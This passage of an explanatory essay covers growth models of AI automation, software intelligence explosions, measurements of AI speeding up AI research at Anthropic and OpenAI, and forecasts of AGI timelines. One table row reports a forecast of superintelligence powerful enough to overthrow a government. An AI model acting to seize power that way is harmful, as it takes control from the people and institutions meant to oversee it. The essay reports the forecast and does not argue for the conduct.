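His better argument is that competition weakens bans. If one American state bans automated factories, investors can build them in another, and a country that forbids them may fall behind one that doesn't. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, more than the rules that restrict nuclear power. But a permissive country would still need chips, machine tools and minerals from elsewhere, so a few governments that controlled those supplies could delay the expansion well beyond their own borders.

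## What automated research would add

Binder's doubling times assume that nobody invents anything after machines replace workers. But research is also work, so a human-equivalent machine could do it. Its discoveries would make later machines cheaper or more productive, and growth could then keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate.

### The ideas feedback loop

For most of history, better technology mainly led to more people. New ideas raised output, the extra output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls this an ideas feedback loop. If a better plough let the same land feed twice as many people, the larger population would have about twice as many new ideas a year, so the next doubling would take about half as long.

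In the figures Davidson uses, world output first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400 and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. So the growth rate took about 6,400 years to rise tenfold, then about 500 years to do so again. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a simple curve to output since 10,000 BCE. If output kept following the curve, it would become infinite by 2047.

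The long record is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody measured output in 5000 BCE, so the early figures rest on rough guesses about population and living standards. A few separate jumps, such as the start of farming and of industry, could also produce much the same figures as a smooth acceleration. The pattern has also failed once already, since growth would have reached 30 percent a year around 1940 if the time needed for a tenfold rise in output had kept shrinking in the same proportion, and it did not.

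Davidson argues that the loop broke in about 1880, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2 percent a year, even though the number of researchers has risen greatly. Machines that do research would restore the loop, because an economy can turn extra output into extra machines.

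This account explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed, which no fitted curve does. But economists already knew about both trends when they built the theory, so explaining them is a weak test of it. Under the theory, growth should also slow if machines don't take over research and the world's population stops growing, because there will eventually be fewer new researchers. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible, and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

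### How fast ideas get harder to find

Economists often describe research with an equation like this:

growth rate of A = R^m × A^(−d)

A is the level of technology and R is research effort. The returns to effort are measured by m. If m is 1, doubling effort doubles progress, but if m is one half, doubling effort raises progress by only 41 percent. Here d no longer stands for depreciation but measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If d is 1, the same effort brings half as much progress once technology has doubled.

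When people do all the research and their number grows at rate n, technology eventually grows at a rate of mn/d. At that rate, the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty. If m is 1, d is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves by 1.33 percent a year, the figure used in earlier examples.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity in several fields by dividing each field's growth rate by its number of researchers. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by about 5 percent a year since the 1930s. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

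If m is 1, research productivity equals A^(−d), so it falls d times as fast as technology grows. Bloom and colleagues put d at about 3.1 for the whole economy. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, slightly faster than in the whole economy, but chip density grew by 35 percent a year, so d is only about 0.2 (6.8 divided by 35). Ideas about chips therefore get harder to find slowly relative to the progress they bring.

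These estimates are limited because past data constrain the ratio of m to d much better than either number alone. If m were one half instead of 1, a d of about 1.6 would fit the data for the whole economy just as well.

### Better software on the same computers

Suppose AI systems do all AI research, but nobody adds any computers. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given computer. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The research equation becomes

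growth rate of A = A^(m−d)

If m is larger than d, each improvement speeds up the next by more than the rising difficulty slows it down, which produces a software-only intelligence explosion. If m is smaller than d, progress continues but keeps slowing.

The table assumes that m is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Value of d | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
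|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 17 months | 75 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With d at 0.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within three and a half years, which is impossible, since even perfect software has to perform some operations. The formula can only describe progress well short of that limit.

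Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses past progress to estimate which case applies. Technology grows at rate mn/d when the number of researchers grows at rate n, so m exceeds d if software improves faster than the number of researchers grows. Forethought finds that AI software probably has improved faster. It concludes that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could lead to dramatically more advanced ones within months, on the same computers.

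Even if this happened, it would not by itself cause explosive economic growth. Jones and Tonetti calculated that unlimited free software would raise American output by only about 2 percent. The effect would be far larger if the improved AI could do other jobs or design a cheaper robot, since growth in an economy run by machines alone depends heavily on their price.

AI could also improve its own hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from loops in which AI designs better chips or helps manufacture more of them. Those loops would be slower to start because they require building chips.

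### When capital grows too

The research equation gives a more dramatic result if machines do every job and people keep investing in more machines. Research effort can then grow even when technology isn't improving, because some of the added machines do research.

In the linear growth model, investment adds sB to each unit of capital every year, where s is the saving rate and B is output per unit of capital. If a constant fraction of machines does research, R grows at the same rate as capital. Ignoring wear, technology settles on a path where it grows at

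m/(1 + d) × sB

B is proportional to A, so when technology doubles, its growth rate also doubles, and the next doubling takes half as long. This hyperbolic growth occurs for any value of m above zero. If ideas are harder to find, growth still accelerates, but later.

In the earlier example of the $50,000 machine, technology improved by a steady 1 percent a year, and the rate at which investment adds to capital doubled in about 70 years. Suppose instead that machines do the research and technology starts out improving by 1 percent a year, with m equal to 1 and d equal to 3.1. The rate then doubles in about 22 years, and the formula reaches infinity roughly 12 years after that. The economy would run into some limit before then, so the date is not a forecast.

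The result is so strong because, under full automation, doubling capital doubles output even without research. Growth would therefore be steady without research, and any return to research makes it accelerate.

Land works against this acceleration. If land has a weight of 5 percent in output, growth still accelerates if m/d exceeds 0.05. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy puts m/d at about 0.32, so research could make up for a land weight of up to 32 percent. At that limit, output would rise with capital to the power 0.68, which matches the threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu found. But this calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between land and capital. With a lower elasticity, research would have to keep finding ways to reduce the need for land.

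*Data-Driven Automation* reaches a similar result without any researchers. In the model, machines learn from data, and every task they do produces more of it. Data never wears out, and it helps machines improve at their existing tasks and take on new ones. The slowdown in automation described earlier assumes a fixed amount of capital. If people can also invest in more capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if the tasks are poor substitutes for one another and each extra piece of data adds much less than the last. Wages stagnate in the long run.

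### Links between research fields

A research field that can't sustain explosive growth alone may do so if advances in other fields speed it up. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of such fields. In the model, growth explodes if two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Advances in one field directly speed up research in others, and they also raise output, which pays for more research.

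In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the condition is that each dollar the economy spends on running AI models must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

A simplified version with two fields, software and chips, shows how the links add up. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, and the amount of AI research depends on the quality of software multiplied by the quality of chips. Progress then accelerates if

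m/d for software + m/d for chips > 1

If m is 1 and d is 1.5 in both fields, each ratio is 0.67. Neither field could keep accelerating by itself, but together they could, because their ratios add up to 1.33.

If AI does only part of the research in a field, the field contributes its ratio multiplied by AI's share. A field where ideas stay easy to find can therefore matter a lot even if AI does little of its research. With Bloom and colleagues' figure for chips, m/d is 5, so automating 5 percent of chip research contributes 0.25. Fully automated software research with a ratio of 0.8 would fall short of the threshold alone but would exceed it with the 0.25 from chips. The example assumes that better chips go into use at once, but in practice putting them into use would take years.

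Davidson and colleagues find a similar result in a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, along with 5 percent of research in other sectors, leads to infinite output within six years. The simulation is simple, so the six-year figure is much less reliable than the main lesson, which is that modest automation outside software can matter a great deal. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding, because the last tasks may be the hardest.

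### Limits on working in parallel

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) disputes the assumption in all these models that more researchers always mean faster progress. Two identical factories produce twice as many robots as one, but two identical research teams may make the same discovery, and making it a second time adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

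Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. AI research has the same problem. If each experiment takes three weeks and depends on the previous result, researchers can complete a sequence of only 17 in a year. More computers would let them run more sequences at once, but only faster experiments would make any one sequence finish sooner.

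A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell calls anything that helps with this "parallelization technology", such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents or a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once. If this technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the standard models are right. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate without making it keep rising indefinitely.

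Machines may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge, so they don't need years of training, and they can share code and results directly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement. But copies of one system also tend to share the same biases, a serious weakness when a field needs a new idea. Trammell jokes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did. Machine researchers could also become more capable as well as more numerous.

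Trammell still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion. Hardly anybody has studied how much the limits of parallel work would slow it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when adding more agents stops helping.

### Experiments, data and copying

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and this may be the most serious obstacle to a software-only explosion. Suppose software efficiency has been growing by 60 percent a year and the number of researchers by 40 percent. The ratio m/d then appears to be 1.5, which is enough for an explosion. But if the computing power available for experiments also grew by 100 percent a year and mattered as much as the researchers did, then research effort grew by about 70 percent a year and m/d was only 0.86, which is too low.

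If the number of computers stayed fixed, this would be worse, because only the researchers' half of research effort could grow. The ratio would be half of 0.86, or 0.43, and progress would slow. It would be higher if AI researchers learned to get more from each experiment. These figures are invented, but they show that an estimate based on counting researchers can be badly wrong.

Another objection is that AI progress depends on data and on good measures of success, which researchers may be unable to automate. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that AI research has many such measures, including how well a system predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also describes a study he did with the Princeton student Jerry Han on training methods from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of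 the progress in the first stage of training than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without being experts in anything else.

Patel's evidence is useful, but it comes from public datasets and covers only the first stage of training. A system learning nursing or plumbing may need data that researchers cannot filter from the internet or generate.

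Companies also learn from each other's discoveries, which limits how far one company can speed up by automating its own research. If half of a company's progress comes from others' ideas, tripling the rate at which it finds its own only doubles its overall progress. If competitors copy the company's ideas, the whole field speeds up, but the company earns less from the experiments it paid for and may invest less in future ones. Trammell points out that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to start a rival firm, so companies may find it easier to keep their discoveries to themselves.

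### What AI companies are finding

AI has already begun to speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic studying this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

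METR estimates that the index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

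METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI systems could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently takes copying seriously. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and improvement may be slower in messier work.

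OpenAI's measurements show how uneven AI's research abilities still are. In September, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report under the same main title, followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main estimates:

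| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The percentages are the share of tasks that AI agents completed without human intervention. Doubling the success rate in seven months is rapid progress, but if failures were independent, an agent that succeeded at 46 percent of tasks would complete five in a row only 2 percent of the time. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users, so research has weak links too. In September, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of coding and experiments.

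A large increase in researchers' speed may therefore produce a much smaller increase in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to find how much researchers' speed must have increased. AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and only software progress has sped up, the rate of software progress must have tripled for the overall rate to double.

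Researchers also need computers to run experiments. If labour and experimental computing matter equally to software progress, tripling that progress without extra computing takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of roughly four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. These self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the equal weights.

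In Cotra's tenfold speed-up, each researcher works ten times as fast. This speeds up research more than hiring ten times as many people would, because a faster researcher can also finish a sequence of dependent steps sooner. But faster progress means that ideas get harder to find sooner, so AI's help would have to keep improving to maintain the new pace. Otherwise, the research equation implies that progress would gradually fall back towards its old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

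## When machines might replace all labour

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. By 1985 office computers ran spreadsheets and robots welded car bodies, but no machine could clean a hotel room. Simon had reasoned from early programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. People find these tasks hard, but a puzzle has complete rules and a fixed starting position, so a program can search through the possible moves. Cleaning a hotel room has neither, so success at puzzles did not mean that machines would soon manage work that people find easier.

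Simon was too early even about games. In their 1957 lecture, he and Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. They had seen a few years of quick progress and could not tell how much work remained. Today's forecasters can reason from far more capable systems, but they still have to guess which abilities machines lack and how long each will take to develop.

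### What current forecasts predict

Forecasts differ by decades partly because they are about different events. An AI that does all AI research might not be able to run a school, and one that does all office work would still need a robotic body to repair a roof. Machines could also become able to do every job long before firms stop employing people.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave very different dates in a conversation with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Erdil co-wrote a review of explosive growth with Besiroglu. Two weeks earlier, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, had published its own forecasts in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Patel had also just announced that he had changed his mind, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).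 At the start of the year he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people, most of a decade away or more.

Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thinks "Minimal AGI" will probably arrive before 2028. He means a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has the most alarming forecast, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey of specialists and forecasters with strong records, gives the latest dates.

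| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI does all AI research | Slightly likelier than not in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
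| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
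| Experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Erdil's "full automation" is the only event in the table that would naturally include plumbing and roofing. The others concern mental work or a particular kind of power, so they could happen while much of the labour force still had jobs that machines could not do.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives the most precise definition of AGI. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also be for sale, and running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system could therefore qualify when it was still too expensive to replace anybody and people still did the remaining tenth of the tasks.

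Both medians also assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the dates would be later without that assumption. The median expert gave such agreement an 80 percent chance. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' figures imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, and even odds in the late 2050s.

Other methods give dates in between. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasts from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate from computing power centred on the 2030s at the start of 2026.

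### The survey of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, so it is more useful as history than as a current forecast. It contains an odd and persistent result. Respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. For a 10 percent chance, the dates were 2027 and 2037.

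The definitions cannot explain a gap of 69 years, because under both, machines must be able to do the work better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires firms to use the machines. But AI Impacts, which runs the survey, asks only when people could build the machines.

The wording probably matters more. Respondents may think of a list of tests when they read "every task" and of surgeons and priests when they read "any occupation". If so, the later date for occupations may reflect practical difficulties that the question about tasks did not bring to mind, or a reluctance to imagine those jobs gone. The answers were also unstable. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey and the date for occupations was 48 years earlier, though people's knowledge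 of those jobs had not changed that much.

A newer wave exists, but its results do not seem to be public. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

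### How forecasters changed their dates

Erdil has long been among the more cautious forecasters who take full automation seriously, which makes the movement in his dates informative.

| When he was asked | What Erdil forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI able to do any job that people could do remotely | About 2063 |
| 2025, by Barnett | The same | About 2055 |
| 2025, by Patel | AI able to do "literally everything" in remote work | Around 2045 |
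| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The two answers from 2025 are ten years apart on nearly the same question, so none of these dates is precise. The direction of change is still clear, and if full automation includes physical work, Erdil has moved further than the dates suggest. In a 2025 conversation with Erdil recorded at Epoch AI, his colleague Matthew Barnett thought that AI capable of transforming the economy was 10 to 15 years away. Erdil's forecast is now at the late end of the range Barnett gave then.

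In that conversation, Barnett asked Erdil why, if every revision brings his date closer, he doesn't make the remaining revisions now. A forecaster who can predict his next change of mind should already have made it. Erdil answered that he had not revised his dates often enough to reveal a bias. It would also be a mistake to extrapolate from them. If his median date kept moving closer at the pace of the past three years, then by 2028 he would be forecasting 2028 itself, but changes of opinion don't follow a physical trend.

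Commercial results changed Erdil's views more than test scores did. In 2023 he expected the leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach yearly revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion. By 2025 he thought they would reach that range in 2028 or 2029. He considers revenue better evidence than skill at mathematics, since mathematicians earn only a tiny share of national wages.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. By the end of 2025, his median forecast for an easier milestone, the automation of coding, was late 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved it up to mid-2028.

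Much of this change comes from two revised judgements. METR measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is how long a software task can be, in human working time, before they fail at it too often. Kokotajlo had thought that this horizon was doubling every 5.5 months and would have to reach three years, at 80 percent success, before AI could replace a company's programmers. He shortened the doubling time to four months and the required horizon to one year.

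In May 2026 METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent success. If a year is 2,000 working hours, steady doubling from there would reach Kokotajlo's old threshold in 2031 and his new one in 2029. Both of his own dates were at least a year earlier because his model lets AI speed up its own progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

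Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panels made the same kind of error. In April 2026 the median expert expected METR's horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the model METR added in May nearly reached that length. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but at either of the doubling times Kokotajlo has used, it would arrive in late 2026.

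This is a good reason to discount slow forecasts about software. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because Todd's comparison covers only 18 months and Simon's early programs also did well over short periods. Forecasters may also overreact to a single good product. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later he tried some newer agents and compared their effect on programming to a magnitude-9 earthquake, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

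### The chance of a software-only explosion

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree most about whether AI could improve itself very quickly on a fixed stock of computers. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent. Both accept that such rapid improvement would change everything else. Kokotajlo expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more examples than a person does to learn, to disappear soon after the rapid improvement starts.

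Their dates make this disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose Erdil thought there was a 15 percent chance that an explosion would bring full automation by 2030, and otherwise expected a gradual process lasting into the 2040s. If he raised only that probability, to just over 50 percent, his median date would jump from 2040 to 2030 or earlier. The two men told Patel that the difference in their probabilities was not huge.

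The biggest reason the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier was METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI's own contribution has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They use several methods to estimate when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7-fold speedup, gives February 2027.

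Most of these results depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An error in either source would move several dates together. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the full model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration this large by November. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why it was wrong but reached no firm conclusion, which makes the model's revised date hard to trust. They say they published quickly and may have made errors.

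Patel was persuaded mainly by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they may value a good new concept more than a hundred proofs. AI companies mostly want a training method that works, and they can test thousands of candidates.

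The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good reply for mathematics, but AI research may have fewer problems that can be stated and checked so exactly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

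That experiment bears directly on the dispute, though AI agents may do better in the next round. The papers were not good enough for experts, but a company might get useful improvements from much less impressive work.

### Agency and physical skill

Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people are easy for machines and the reverse, has an evolutionary explanation. Natural selection has been improving animals' ability to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, but it has had almost no time to improve people's ability to do algebra. Engineers therefore have much more to match when they build a robotic hand than when they build a calculator.

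Erdil adds a way to guess which abilities will be hard to automate, based on how much people differ in them. Machines needed about 100,000 times as much computing, counting better software, to go from the level of an ordinary club chess player to that of a world champion. Yet the two players' brains are about the same size and use about the same energy. Evolution would not have left such a large gap in an ability that mattered for survival, so it probably never optimised chess. By contrast, almost everybody can use a fork or write with a pencil, so these abilities will probably be harder to automate. Barnett suggests assembling IKEA furniture as a test for robots, because most people can do it and nobody finds it impressive.

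Erdil calls this a tendency with exceptions. Language is a large exception. Evolution has had a long time to work on speech, and nearly everyone speaks fluently, but machines learned to write fluent prose well before they could assemble a bookcase. They had billions of pages to learn from. If data matter as much as evolutionary history, robots might catch up quickly once somebody collects enough recordings of people working with their hands.

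The paradox also applies to some office work. In 2025 Erdil's favourite example was an AI model, Claude, playing *Pokémon Red*. It had been trained on many guides to the game and could have advised a stuck player, but it spent days lost in one cave. Barnett had seen a web-browsing agent reread the same page repeatedly because it could not find the button for the next one. These systems lacked agency, the ability to pursue a goal over a long time and adjust the plan when something goes wrong. Erdil thought AI had progressed far more slowly in agency than in mathematics.

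Erdil's co-author Tamay Besiroglu turned this into a rough timetable in a 2025 interview with Patel. Over about ten years, AI developers had increased the computing used in training by nine or ten factors of ten. A major new ability, such as playing complex games, using language or reasoning, had arrived about every three years, or every three factors of ten. Besiroglu thought machines might still need several more, perhaps including agency and staying on track over very long tasks. Computing could grow by only another three or four factors of ten before it took up a noticeable share of world output, which at the earlier rate would bring just one more ability.

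The weakness of this argument is that the date it predicts depends on how abilities are counted. Treating reasoning and agency as one ability gives a much earlier date than treating them as four. Patel objected that teaching models to reason had taken only a small fraction of the computing used to train them, so agency might not take much either. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight, because it depended on years of work on larger models, better data and faster hardware.

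Erdil has since become much more optimistic about AI agency. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online shop with many thousands of them. In 2025, when both men were sceptics, Besiroglu said that an AI finishing an unfamiliar new game from Steam would change his mind substantially and show that they had been too cautious.

### Performance on paid work and by robots

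*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the broadest evidence on ordinary office tasks. Experienced workers evaluated AI output over 60,000 times on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, drawn from the US government's list of what each occupation does. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models produced acceptable work roughly 60 percent of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. Performance rose gradually across most kinds of task instead of jumping in a few. If the trend continues, the success rate on most such tasks will be between 88 and 97 percent by 2030.

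Even the top of that range falls well short of what a whole job requires. A 40-hour week contains about 27 tasks of that length. If failures were independent, a system that succeeded at each task 97 percent of the time would complete a week without a failure 44 percent of the time. At 88 percent, it would do so only 3 percent of the time. Perfection is too strict a standard, because people also make mistakes and firms can check important work. But the study used a standard of "minimally sufficient", which is too low for many jobs, and included only tasks that a language model could attempt.

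Patel forecasts an early date, but he agrees that today's models cannot take over white-collar jobs. In his reply to critics, he says that people who expect this misunderstand what a job involves, because the models lack a basic ability to learn as they work. An employee improves over six months by learning how the firm operates. Patel expects automated research to supply the missing ability, so his forecast for office work depends almost entirely on his forecast for AI research.

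In 2025, Erdil made a related point about jobs. Booking flights takes up only a small part of a travel agent's day, although it is the task people associate with the job. A machine that could book any flight would therefore leave most of the job untouched.

Workers and AI developers judge the same technology very differently. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff and 26 percent of other adults said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less.

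Some of the gap probably arises because many of Anthropic's staff write software, which AI does unusually well. They know more than nurses do about the next models but less about nursing, so neither group is an obvious authority on the whole labour market. Anthropic's staff also work for a company that sells the technology, although that alone would not make them misreport how long their tasks take.

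Robots are much further behind. Erdil, who expects full automation in 2040, forecasts that only by the end of 2027 will AI be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Laundry is also one of the easier household jobs, since dropping a shirt doesn't break it or hurt anyone.

In factories, machines have done repetitive work such as welding for decades. The remaining workers mostly do what fixed machines cannot, such as handling floppy parts or dealing with jams. General-purpose robots have barely begun to replace them. According to Epoch AI, about 17,000 humanoid robots are currently made each year, too few to have had much effect on the world's labour force even if every one worked perfectly. Forecasts that machines will do all labour by 2030 can only come true if robots become far better and their number increases hugely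 within four years.

### How quickly firms adopt machines

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform the economy. But they think the speed of that transformation will depend on people and organisations, which change slowly. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They see trials as an obstacle that might be reduced, and want researchers to ask whether some testing could be done on computers and how regulators would have to change.

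The argument goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so the term does not imply small effects. In a talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) distinguished inventing a technology from designing useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. He argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work, because the later stages also take time.

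Electricity is the standard example. Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, but electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until around 1920. Owners had to replace buildings designed around a single steam engine before they got much benefit. A similar delay of almost 40 years would move Patel's date from 2030 to the late 2060s, even if he were exactly right about the technology.

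The delay would probably be shorter for human-equivalent machines. When electric motors arrived, people had to redesign factories, retrain staff and persuade boards, which was slow. Machines that could do every job could do this work too. New firms could also start with machines and hardly any employees, then take customers from older firms that had been slow to change. Earlier technologies are weak evidence of how long the delay would be, because none of them could manage its own adoption.

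Some delays would remain. A machine cannot grant itself a licence to practise law, and a drug trial that measures patients' health after five years must last five years. Kapoor and colleagues consider self-driving cars safer than human drivers but mention that the cars still meet resistance. Voters whose jobs are at risk may resist automation much more strongly.

Narayanan makes an exception for an abrupt break caused by AI improving itself. He takes the possibility seriously but says he is not very worried about it. So his forecast also depends on the question Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about, though less than theirs do, because he expects AI to take time to spread whatever happens in the laboratory.

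### Results to look for by 2030

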